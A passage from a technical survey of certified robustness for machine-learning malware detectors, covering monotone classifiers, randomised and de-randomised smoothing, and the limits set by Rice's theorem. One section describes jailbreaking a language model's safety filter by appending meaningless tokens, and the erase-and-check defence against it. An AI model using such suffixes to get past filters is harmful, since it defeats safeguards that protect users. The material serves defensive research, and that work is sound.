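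They kept only those yes-or-no features of an existing detector that an attacker can't easily change, or can easily change in only one direction. They dropped those that are easy to change both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 categories, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

Incer and colleagues had to redefine some features to make them monotone. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that conceals a program's contents. An attacker who switches packers turns one of these features off and another on, so the researchers replaced them all with a single feature for the presence of any packer. They also merged the features for two ways of importing the same library, and replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

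The attacker in their threat model knows the classifier completely and may make any number of changes that take little effort and don't risk breaking the malware. Which changes take little effort is a matter of judgement. For example, they treat the packer feature as monotone because an attacker who uses a packer presumably has a reason to, although he could stop using it.

Incer and colleagues trained boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint on scans from VirusTotal and tested them on the 40,000 scans that followed, at five dates. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9% false alarms. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The two classifiers differ in both their features and the constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much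 each contributes.

They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program whenever either a monotone or an ordinary classifier flags it. One such pair detected 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware, and the attacker cannot evade those detections with the allowed changes. The ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, which may be open to evasion. So p is at least 0.77 among the malware that this pair flags.

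Others have since adopted the idea. Microsoft credits it to Incer and colleagues and explains that attackers would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to execution logs, where each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it. A detector can therefore flag a program while it is still running, because nothing the program does later can reverse the verdict.

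### Whether every robust detector is monotone

Gimenez and colleagues also argue for a converse, that every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. In their Proposition 2, if f is robust, there are functions g and h such that

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P,

and the combination of f and h is monotone. Here g processes the feature vector, and f combined with h is the new classifier.

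As stated, this holds for every classifier, robust or not. Let g be the score f itself, and let h map each score to some feature vector with that score. Then f(h(s)) = s, which is monotone, and the equation holds. To get a guarantee from Proposition 1, we also need to know that no allowed transformation lowers the processed features g(φ(P)).

Gimenez and colleagues rank feature vectors by their scores and infer from robustness that P ≼ P′ implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). This doesn't follow from their Definition 1, the universal claim of the first section. That definition requires only that flagged programs stay flagged, so a flagged program's score may fall as long as it doesn't drop below the threshold τ.

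A detector can be robust even if an allowed change lowers its score. Suppose the toy detector's score is instead a + 1/(b + 2) and its threshold is 2. The score is at most 1.5 when a is 1 and above 2 when a is 2 or more, so this detector makes the same decisions as the rule a ≥ 2 and is robust at every budget. Yet adding one string to the program at (2, 0) lowers its score from 2.5 to about 2.33. No monotone classifier can reproduce these scores from processed features that never fall under allowed changes, because its score would never fall either.

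The result holds if we use the detector's decision in place of its score. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 otherwise. Definition 1 is then equivalent to the condition that P ≼ P′ implies d(P) ≤ d(P′). If d(P) is 0, the inequality always holds, and if d(P) is 1, robustness requires d(P′) to be 1. So d is a feature that no allowed change can lower, and "flag when d is at least 1" is a monotone classifier on it. Every robust detector's decisions can be written in this form, even if an allowed change can lower its score.

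The repaired result is correct but not very informative. The processed feature is the robust detector's own verdict, so computing it requires already having that detector. A more informative choice would be the lowest score that the adversary can reach from P. An allowed change from P to P′ never lowers this score, because everything reachable from P′ is also reachable from P. However, computing it requires solving the search problem of the previous section.

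The result shows that a monotone classifier can reproduce any robust set of decisions, provided the designer is free to choose the features. It does not cover monotone classifiers on a fixed set of features. Herzog and colleagues cite Gimenez and colleagues as having shown that monotonicity is necessary for robustness to additions. Such robustness does require monotone decisions, but it does not require monotone scores. Herzog and colleagues draw this distinction elsewhere in the same paper, where they call a score that never falls the stronger property.

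### Learning the features from examples of attacks

Selecting features by hand takes an expert who knows what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues therefore built ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), which learns the processing step g from examples of altered malware.

Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first by 1 and raises the count of the second by 1. A monotone classifier cannot safely use the first count alone, but it can use the sum of the two counts, which stays the same.

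ERDALT searches for such combinations automatically. A perturbation vector, δ = φ(t(P)) − φ(P), is the change that one transformation makes to the features. In this example it is (−1, 1). ERDALT puts a linear layer L, a matrix multiplication with no constant term, in front of a monotone neural network. Training pushes L towards a matrix that makes every entry of L(δ) at least 0 for all known perturbation vectors. Weights of (1, 1) on the two counts give 0, which is acceptable, but weights of (1, 0) give −1, which is not. In the toy detector, δ is (0, 1). ERDALT would have to drop the original weights (2, −1) because they give −1, but it could keep the count of suspicious imports by using weights (1, 0).

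According to Proposition 3, ERDALT is robust if the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite and known during training. For the proof, take a program P′ that the adversary makes from P in n steps, with perturbation vectors δ₁, …, δₙ. Because L is linear,

L(φ(P′)) = L(φ(P)) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ L(φ(P)).

The monotone network then gives P′ at least the score of P, for any n.

Both premises can fail. Training penalises negative entries of L(δ) but balances this penalty against the detection error, so some may remain. This is easy to check afterwards by multiplying the matrix by each known vector. The other premise, that the set is finite and known, is harder to guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues motivate it by assuming that a transformation changes the features by the same amount in every program. This assumption holds for simple counts but not for proportions. Adding 1,000 non-zero bytes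 to a file that is half zeros lowers the share of zeros to 25% if the file has 1,000 bytes, but only to 45% if it has 9,000. The side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues describe also differ between host programs.

Training can omit any vector that is a sum of positive multiples of the known vectors, because if L gives no negative entries for the known vectors, it gives none for such a sum. But nobody can confirm that every unseen vector is such a sum, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

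### Eight attacks on 200 programs

Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, with a set of 40 features they selected by hand. They chose features that an attacker without the source code can't easily lower, such as the number of sections or imported functions. They trained each model on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs, then tested it on 55,000 malicious programs from other families and 4,611 harmless ones.

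The robustness test ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the model detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks came from one software package and could observe only the model's output. In the table, robustness is the share of programs for which every attack failed. The paper's written definition is the reverse, but its discussion of the results fits only this reading. AUC is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

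| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

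Three models on the 40 features have a measured robustness of 100%, but only the two monotone ones are proven robust, and the proof holds only if the attacker cannot lower any of the 40 features. The third model, an ordinary neural network, may well have a feature that lowers the score as it rises and that eight attacks, given a minute each, failed to exploit. These attacks failed in all 200 cases, which still allows them a success rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. Making the models monotone lowered AUC by about 21 points for the network and about 16 for the trees. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest as a compromise, although it has no guarantee.

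On EMBER, the attacks got 57 of the 200 programs past the monotone network and 36 past the ordinary one. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because its first condition fails. EMBER records what share of a file each byte value makes up, and an attacker can lower that share by adding other content. If a monotone classifier treats a high share of some byte value as suspicious, lowering that share lowers the score.

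In the next comparison, each defence could use 1,033 altered programs. The simplest defence, which Gimenez and colleagues call PV feature selection, discards every feature that appears in any known perturbation vector. Adversarial training retrains the model on the altered programs.

| Defence, on EMBER | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
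| PV feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| PV feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

The attacks evaded ERDALT with 8 of the 200 programs. Proposition 3 rules out evasion when its premises hold, so at least one premise must have failed. Either the attacks produced perturbation vectors that the training examples didn't cover, or L still had negative entries for known vectors, or both. Of the three models with PV feature selection, only the monotone trees meet both conditions of Proposition 1, and only for the known vectors. They also have the lowest AUC.

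Removing parts of ERDALT confirms that the two conditions work together. The plain network's robustness is 82.0%. The monotone constraint alone lowers it to 71.5%, the linear layer alone raises it to 91.0%, and both together raise it to 96.0%. On these features, the added robustness did not reduce this network's AUC, which is 93.0% for the full version and 91.6% for the plain one.

### Monotone in every layer

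*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest monotone classifier, a weighted sum of yes-or-no features in which no weight is negative. During training, features typical of harmless software get weights near zero. These features help to set the threshold but cannot lower a new program's score.

If only the final layer of a neural network has non-negative inputs and weights, the score may not be monotone in the features, because an added feature may lower the values that reach that layer. Fleshman and colleagues write that this constraint is enough to extend the method to a neural network. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer of DeepDrebin, their strongest attack let practically all the malware that the detector had flagged evade it. None of their five attacks succeeded once every weight was non-negative.

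Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer in their own implementation and reported that evasions fell to almost 0% for malware. One of their detectors was MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later researchers still evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content, and traces the failure to the network's first step, which uses a table to replace each byte with eight numbers. MalConv fills the unused space after the end of a file with a special padding value. An appended byte replaces some of this padding, and its eight numbers may be smaller than those for the padding. The non-negative weights in the later layers then pass the decrease on to the score.

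### The price in detection

A monotone detector cannot count anything as evidence of harmlessness. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started from a fully resistant network with non-negative weights and then loosened the restrictions to win back accuracy, which gives up the proof. Herzog and colleagues kept the proof and changed the architecture instead. They measured the cost for four kinds of Android detector over 30 months, with monthly retraining and no attacks:

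| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets is a malware detector that converts each text string in an app's feature list into 200 numbers, independently of the other strings, and then takes the highest value in each position across all strings. An added string can raise a maximum but never lower it. A final layer with non-negative weights turns the 200 maxima into a score. This is a practical instance of the decomposition that Gimenez and colleagues describe, in which a monotone classifier follows a processing step whose outputs additions cannot lower. The strings can be converted by an unconstrained neural network, because taking the maximum ensures that added strings cannot lower any of the 200 values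 passed to the final layer. When the final layer was also unconstrained, the strongest attack allowed 96.5% of the malware that the detector had flagged to evade it.

The monotonicity constraint also hurts MalSets less because its features are more detailed, covering every string rather than a fixed vocabulary of 10,000. If a harmless app contains all the features a monotone detector uses from a piece of malware, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware with the fixed vocabulary, but for only 3% with all strings.

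The ranking changed when Herzog and colleagues ran a test in which the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining. The ordinary version of MalSets fell from an F1 of 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps from being selected for labelling by analysts. The monotone version stayed at 38.4 in both cases, the highest of any detector tested.

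## Certificates for a bounded number of edits

The proof for monotone classifiers covers any number of changes, provided none of them lowers a feature, but it requires a classifier that never counts anything as evidence of harmlessness. Randomised smoothing lets the classifier use any evidence and lets the adversary add, remove or replace content anywhere, but its guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of edits.

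Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into one that decides by vote. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of an object and flags the object as malicious if the fraction of flagged copies exceeds a threshold. Let μ be the probability that the base classifier flags a random copy. If two objects differ by only a few edits, their random copies have nearly the same distribution, so μ cannot differ much between them. An object whose μ is far above the threshold therefore stays flagged after a few edits. This argument uses only μ and the way the copies are made, so the base classifier can be a neural network of any size, and its weights don't have to be analysed.

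### How RS-Del derives a radius

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to programs that a detector reads as raw bytes. It makes each copy of a program by deleting each byte independently with probability q. The adversary may delete, insert or replace single bytes, and the edit distance between two files is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. The certified radius, which corresponds to the budget T, is the largest number of edits that provably cannot change the verdict.

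Suppose the adversary replaces r bytes.

1. With probability qʳ, a random copy contains none of these r bytes. The original and the altered file produce such copies with the same probabilities, because they differ only in the missing bytes.
2. All other copies together have probability 1 − qʳ, so they contribute at most 1 − qʳ to the original file's vote μ.
3. At least μ − (1 − qʳ) of the vote therefore comes from copies that the two files share, and the base classifier flags these for both files.

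The altered file's vote is thus at least μ − 1 + qʳ. The detector still flags the file if this is at least ν, the share of votes needed for a flag, which is normally 1/2. Solving for r gives the radius in the paper:

r* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log q⌋.

Similar arguments show that the vote is at least qʳμ after r insertions, and at least 1 − (1 − μ)/qʳ after r deletions. Within the certified range, neither bound is lower than the one for replacements. Huang and colleagues prove that a mixture of r edits is no worse than r replacements, using the longest sequence of bytes that both files contain in the same order. Random deletion alone therefore protects against all three kinds of edit.

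The certificate covers more edits if the adversary can make only one kind. With μ = 0.99 and q = 0.995, the formulas certify 134 edits of any kind, 136 if all are insertions, or 780 if all are deletions. The paper's table swaps the insertion and deletion formulas because it counts edits from the altered file back to the original.

### One radius with numbers

Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a real program, because the number of possible copies doubles with every byte. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to decide the verdict. They use another 4,000 to calculate a lower bound on μ that holds with 95% confidence, and put that bound into the formula in place of μ.

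Take a deletion probability of 99.5%, and suppose that the base classifier flags 3,960 of the 4,000 copies. The lower bound on μ is then about 0.987, and

r* = ⌊log(0.513) / log(0.995)⌋ = ⌊133.2⌋ = 133.

Other votes give these radii:

| Copies flagged, of 4,000 | Lower bound on μ | Certified radius in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 137 |
| 3,960 | 0.987 | 133 |
| 3,000 | 0.738 | 54 |
| 2,100 | 0.512 | 2 |

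Even if μ were known to be exactly 1, the radius would be only 138. The median radius in the experiments was 137, so the vote was practically unanimous for at least half of the files, and a more confident base classifier could hardly have raised the median. To certify more edits at the same threshold, the defender has to delete more bytes.

### What the confidence level covers

The remaining 5% covers the chance that the random draw of 4,000 copies includes too many that look malicious. It is not the adversary's chance of evasion on each attempt. If a defender certifies 1,000 files, on average up to 50 of the certificates may claim too large a radius. Raising the confidence level to 99.995% per file limits the chance that any of the 1,000 certificates is wrong to at most 5%, and reduces the radius only slightly, to 137 for a unanimous vote.

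The certificate also applies to the exact μ, whereas the deployed detector decides by a finite vote. A variant at the edge of the radius may have a μ only just above 1/2, and a vote among 1,000 copies would then miss it almost half the time. If the detector draws new copies for every submission, the adversary can submit the same file until it passes. A defender who wants the guarantee to hold for the deployed detector should therefore certify a smaller radius, so that μ stays clearly above 1/2.

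### The cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues used MalConv as the base classifier and adjusted it so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm. They tested it on two collections of Windows programs: Sleipnir2, which they assembled from public sources, and VTFeed, which came from VirusTotal.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Accuracy, VTFeed | Median radius in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
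| None | 98.9% | 98.9% | No certificate |
| 97% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 86.9% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | Not reported | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | Not reported | 688 |

The paper's main result is that, at 99.5% deletion, the detector correctly classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. On VTFeed, accuracy had already fallen by 12 percentage points at a radius of 68 bytes, so the small loss of accuracy on Sleipnir2 may not carry over to other collections.

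Surprisingly, a detector can work when each copy keeps only one byte in 200. About 99% of the bytes appear in at least one of 1,000 copies, so the vote as a whole uses nearly all of the file. But the base classifier rarely gets two neighbouring bytes in the same copy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on evidence that survives deletion, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value.

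The voting also takes time. At 95% deletion, certifying the Sleipnir2 test set of about 13,900 files took 65 hours of computing, or 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes for the whole set without smoothing.

A defender can get a larger radius for malware by flagging a file even when fewer than half of its copies look malicious. With ν = 0.05, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless ones. Making the base classifier stricter kept false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed at about 7%.

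That loss is arguably an advantage. A certificate of 137 bytes around a harmless program means the detector will also pass every malicious program within 137 edits of it, including the same program with a short piece of malicious code inserted. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". These differ by one word, so a classifier certified to give the same answer for every one-word change must be wrong about one of them.

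### 128 bytes for someone who edits programs

For a file of 10 KB, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10^606 different files, so no exhaustive search could replace the proof. The choice of byte values contributes a factor of about 10^308, and the choice of edit positions contributes the rest. But almost all of these files are broken programs that no adversary would use, so the total is very weak evidence of protection from real attacks.

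It is more useful to compare the certificate with the changes that attackers make. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules, written for the pattern-matching tool YARA, on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore evade most of these rules with few enough edits for the certificate to cover. Other attacks change far more bytes. The table shows the median number they changed and their success rates on Sleipnir2 and VTFeed.

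| Kind of change | Median size | ASR without smoothing | ASR with RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Relocation of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Replacement of unused bytes | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Addition of harmless content | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

The model in these tests deleted 97% of the bytes and had a median certified radius of 22, so the three larger attacks were hundreds or thousands of times larger than its certificates covered. Smoothing still often made evasion less frequent, but it made evasion more frequent for two of the attacks on one of the two collections.

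The figure of 54.1% for added content also makes RS-Del look more robust than it is. When the same attack was optimised against the undefended model and the results were then submitted to RS-Del, 99.6% of the Sleipnir2 malware evaded detection. The direct attack was less successful because its search was poor. If the base classifier does rely on byte frequencies, adding two megabytes of harmless content would shift them effectively.

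Huang and colleagues also tried deleting whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, but this radius counts edits to instructions and similar units, each of which may contain several bytes. This is closer to how programmers change code. However, the count depends on the software that divides the file into instructions. One inserted byte may cause it to divide the following code differently, which would count as more than one edit.

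### Voting over chunks

Attackers usually add content to programs in a few continuous blocks. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to certify much larger changes. Its detector cuts the file into equal-sized windows, runs a MalConv classifier on each and takes the majority vote. There are few enough windows to classify all of them, so the method needs no random sampling and the certificate holds with certainty. Researchers call this approach de-randomised smoothing.

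A continuous run of p altered bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of size w, where the extra window allows for a run that starts in the middle of one. Each window that changes its vote narrows the majority by 2, so the verdict cannot change if votes for malicious outnumber votes for harmless by more than 2Δ. DRSM's accuracy was 98.18%, compared with 98.61% for ordinary MalConv and 88.36% for a version with non-negative weights. DRSM classified up to 53.97% of files correctly with a certificate, depending on how much the attacker could change.

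Inserting content in the middle of a file shifts everything after it, so the later windows contain different bytes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, solve this problem by padding the header and every section of the program with zeros to a multiple of the window size, which they call the chunk size. Inserted content then doesn't change how the other sections are divided into windows. It mostly adds votes instead of altering existing ones, so their theorem for insertions requires a majority of only Δ.

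That requirement is one vote too low if the inserted content begins in the unused end of an existing chunk. For example, a 7-byte file split into 4-byte chunks has two chunks, and if both are flagged, the majority is 2. Appending 4 bytes gives a Δ of 2, so the file satisfies the theorem. But the new bytes alter the second chunk and start a third, and if both are then classified as harmless, the vote is 2 to 1 for harmless. Requiring a majority of Δ + 1 fixes the theorem, and the correction hardly matters in files with hundreds of chunks.

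For example, a 100 KB program might be split into 200 chunks of 512 bytes, of which the base classifier flags 180. Flagged chunks outnumber unflagged ones by 160, so up to 80 chunks can change their vote without overturning the result. This certifies the program against replacement of any continuous run of up to 40,448 bytes and against insertion of a block of about 80,000 bytes. But replacing 81 bytes, each in a different flagged chunk, could overturn the vote. RS-Del with a radius of 137 covers those 81 scattered edits but not a continuous run of 200 bytes. Neither certificate implies the other, so a defender has to know whether the adversary will make few changes or many changes close together.

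Gibert and colleagues found that a chunk-based MalConv with 512-byte chunks was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point below the ordinary version. The next table shows the share of test files that the chunk-based version classified correctly with a certificate, by the size of the change relative to the file.

| Size of change | Continuous replacement | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the file | 93.5% | 94.9% |
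| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

RS-Del's median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file size, so the chunk certificates are much closer to the scale on which people modify programs. But they have a firm upper limit, because an adversary who inserts as much harmless content as the file already contains can outvote every original chunk. Doubling the size of a small program is easy, and Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell sharply when they did so.

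They also attacked 500 malicious programs with a combination of displaced content, extended sections, new sections and appended bytes. The ordinary MalConv detected 33.0% of the altered programs and the chunk-based version detected 85.2%. The certificates guaranteed that the chunk-based version would detect at least 81.6% under any insertions of the sizes used. The best possible attack within those limits would therefore leave between 81.6% and 85.2% detected, an unusually narrow range for this field.

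In the same test, RS-Del detected 66.0%, but its settings make the comparison doubtful. Gibert and colleagues report a deletion probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90% of the bytes. At 3%, the radius formula gives 0 even for a unanimous vote. Either 3% is the share of bytes kept, or Gibert and colleagues tested a version of RS-Del that could not have certified anything.

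### Noise on features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* measures change in the feature space instead. Each program becomes a vector of 2,381 numbers, which the method divides into groups of about 50. For every noisy copy it sets a fifth of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation σ of 0.3, to a tenth of the remaining features. From the vote, it calculates a lower bound on μ at 99.9% confidence and a radius

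R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The claim is that no feature vector within a straight-line distance R of the original changes the verdict. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious, the lower bound is about 0.78 and R is about 0.23. With the 50 copies used in the experiments, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of no more than about 0.3.

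This radius is very small for an adversary who edits programs. If a feature is a plain count, adding one section or import changes it by 1, which already exceeds the radius. Rescaling the features would change the numbers, but an analyst would still have to work out how far each real transformation, with its side effects, moves the feature vector.

The proof also has a gap. The formula for R comes from earlier work in which every feature receives Gaussian noise. Here, each feature receives noise in only 8% of the copies, is set to zero in 20% and keeps its exact value in the other 72%. Suppose the base classifier flags a vector when its first feature is at least 5 or exactly 0, and a program has the value 5. The classifier flags about 96% of the program's copies, so with enough copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. Lowering the feature to 4.99 changes the result for all the copies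 that keep the exact value, and the flagged share falls to about 24%. A change of 0.01 therefore overturns a verdict certified for changes of up to about 0.5. The paper's base classifier consists of decision trees, which also compare features with thresholds.

The experiments showed little benefit from smoothing against automatically rewritten malware, because the classifier without smoothing still detected 99.80% of it, against 99.86% with smoothing. The two differed more only when the researchers added artificial noise of the kind the smoothed classifier had trained on.

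### Erasing tokens from prompts

A language model's filter may block a harmful request but let it through once the user adds a string of seemingly meaningless text. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It assumes that the adversary can add at most d tokens, which are the words or word fragments into which a language model divides text.

In the simplest case, the adversary can add tokens only at the end of a prompt. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the prompt if it classifies any of these versions as harmful. If the adversary added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the filter blocks the altered prompt whenever it would have blocked the original.

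If the underlying filter always gives the same answer to the same text, this proof needs no vote or confidence level. The filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts is a lower bound on its rate after any such attack. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses. Erase-and-check may still block one of these if the filter flags a shortened version, but an attacker can add a few more tokens so that erase-and-check no longer tests that version.

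The cost depends on where the adversary can put the tokens. For an altered prompt of 120 tokens:

| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20, at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20, in one block anywhere | 2,211 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 288,101 |
| Up to 20, scattered anywhere | More than 10²² |

RS-Del avoids this growth by sampling. It needs enough copies that the original could also have produced, though none has to be the original itself. However, its base classifier has to recognise malicious content from heavily damaged copies, while erase-and-check needs a filter that works on intact requests.

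Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the underlying filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts, and 2,211 would block practically all of them. The real rate should be lower because the versions of one prompt resemble each other, so their errors tend to coincide. But erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, erasing the last four words of "How do I kill a process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill".

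## What happens when the list of capabilities is incomplete

Erase-and-check protects a filter against users who add tokens to a harmful request, but not against users who reword it, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original wording. The other guarantees described so far also hold only for a particular capability set C, and p can be much lower for an adversary with just one more capability.

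### One more transformation

Suppose an analyst has proved a guarantee for C and then learns that the adversary can also perform a transformation t. Let C′ be the enlarged set. The best adversary can keep its old policy and ignore t, so its chance of evasion cannot fall. For every state s,

V*(s) under C ≤ V*(s) under C′,

and p under C′ is therefore at most p under C. How far p falls depends on the classifier and on t, and nothing in the original proof limits the fall.

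The monotone version of the toy detector flags a program when a is at least 2. Its p is 1 at every budget if the adversary can only add harmless strings. If the adversary can also hide one suspicious import per step, which lowers a by 1, the program at (3, 1) passes after two steps and the program at (6, 0) after five.

| Budget T | p, adding strings only | p, adding strings and hiding imports |
|---|---|---|
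| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 0 |

At T = 5 both programs evade, so one extra transformation lowers p from 1 to 0. The original detector, with its score of 2a − b, does equally well against this adversary, because hiding an import lowers that score by 2 and the two programs again need two and five steps to evade. For these programs, the monotone version has lost its advantage but still raises more false alarms.

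Some omissions don't invalidate the guarantee. If the proof used a closed set of states, the analyst only has to check whether the omitted capability t can lead out of that set. If it cannot, the same set proves the guarantee for C′. For the monotone toy detector, replacing one harmless string with another passes this check because it leaves a unchanged, but hiding an import fails it. A failure means the old proof no longer works, although a different proof might.

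### Sequences that mix two lists

A classifier can be robust against each of two capability sets but not against an adversary who has both. Suppose a detector flags a program if it has at least two suspicious imports or at most three harmless strings, and it flags both toy programs. An adversary who can only add strings can't get either program past the detector, because the suspicious imports remain. An adversary who can only hide imports also fails, because both programs still have at most three harmless strings. So p is 1 against each of these adversaries at every budget.

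An adversary who can both hide imports and add strings gets the program at (3, 1) past the detector by hiding two imports and adding three strings. The program at (6, 0) requires five hidden imports and four added strings. Against this adversary, p is 1/2 at T = 5 and 0 from T = 9 onwards.

Most sequences also mix transformations from both lists. With five transformations in each list and a budget of ten, there are 10 billion sequences of full length, and only about 20 million of them use a single list. Testing each list separately therefore leaves out 99.8% of the full-length sequences.

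Chen and colleagues' work on PDF classifiers is a practical example of an incomplete list. They verified that a malicious file stays flagged after deletions within any one subtree and, separately, after insertions within any one subtree. A file can have both properties and still evade detection after a deletion in one subtree and an insertion in another, because none of their five properties covers that combination.

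Universal claims, however, do combine. If every flagged program stays flagged after any single change from either list, then a mixed sequence of changes cannot evade the detector, because the program is still flagged after each step. The detector in the example doesn't meet this condition, since it flags a program at (1, 3) but passes it once the adversary adds a string. Analysts who expect to extend their list later therefore have good reason to prefer a universal claim to a value of p.

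### When the list contains every rewrite

If an analyst tries to avoid omissions by letting C contain every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour, no useful detector can withstand the adversary, as Dalla Preda and colleagues concluded. The reason is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it produces for each input, however long it takes. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

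To apply this to malware, suppose that a detector D always finishes and never loses a flagged program to a rewrite in C.

1. If programs P and P′ behave alike, C contains a rewrite from P to P′ and another from P′ to P. If D flags either program, it must therefore flag the other, so its verdict depends only on behaviour.
2. Suppose that D flags some programs and passes others. Let L be a program that runs forever without producing any output. Assume that D passes L, and let M be a program that D flags.
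3. Take any program Q, with its input built in. Construct a new program that first runs Q, discards Q's output and then does what M does.
4. If Q finishes, the new program behaves like M, so D flags it. If Q never finishes, the new program behaves like L, so D passes it.
5. D's verdict therefore reveals whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so D cannot exist.

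If D flags L instead, the same argument works when we replace M with a program that D passes. The only detectors left are those that flag every program and those that flag none.

A defender cannot repair an imperfect detector with a list of exceptions either. Suppose a detector flags infinitely many programs and passes at least one, and only finitely many of the flagged programs have a rewrite that passes. If the defender changed the detector to pass those programs too, it would still flag some programs and pass others, but no flagged program would have a rewrite that passes, which is impossible by the preceding proof.

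None of this determines p for a real population of malware, since the proof shows only that evading rewrites exist, not that attackers can find them. Attackers do have an advantage, though, because they can build a computation whose result they know but the detector cannot easily work out, much as in the construction in step 3. Pierazzi and colleagues used such conditions in their attack on Android detectors, so that code analysis would not recognise that the added code never runs.

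Designers can get around the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions. One way is to consider only programs with a fixed amount of memory. Such a program must either finish or return to an earlier state, so a detector could in principle run it until one of these happens. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A practical detector can instead judge what a program does within a time limit, such as the 150 seconds that AutoRobust's sandbox allowed. Delaying an action beyond the limit then changes the verdict, although the original and delayed programs behave alike in the theorem's sense.

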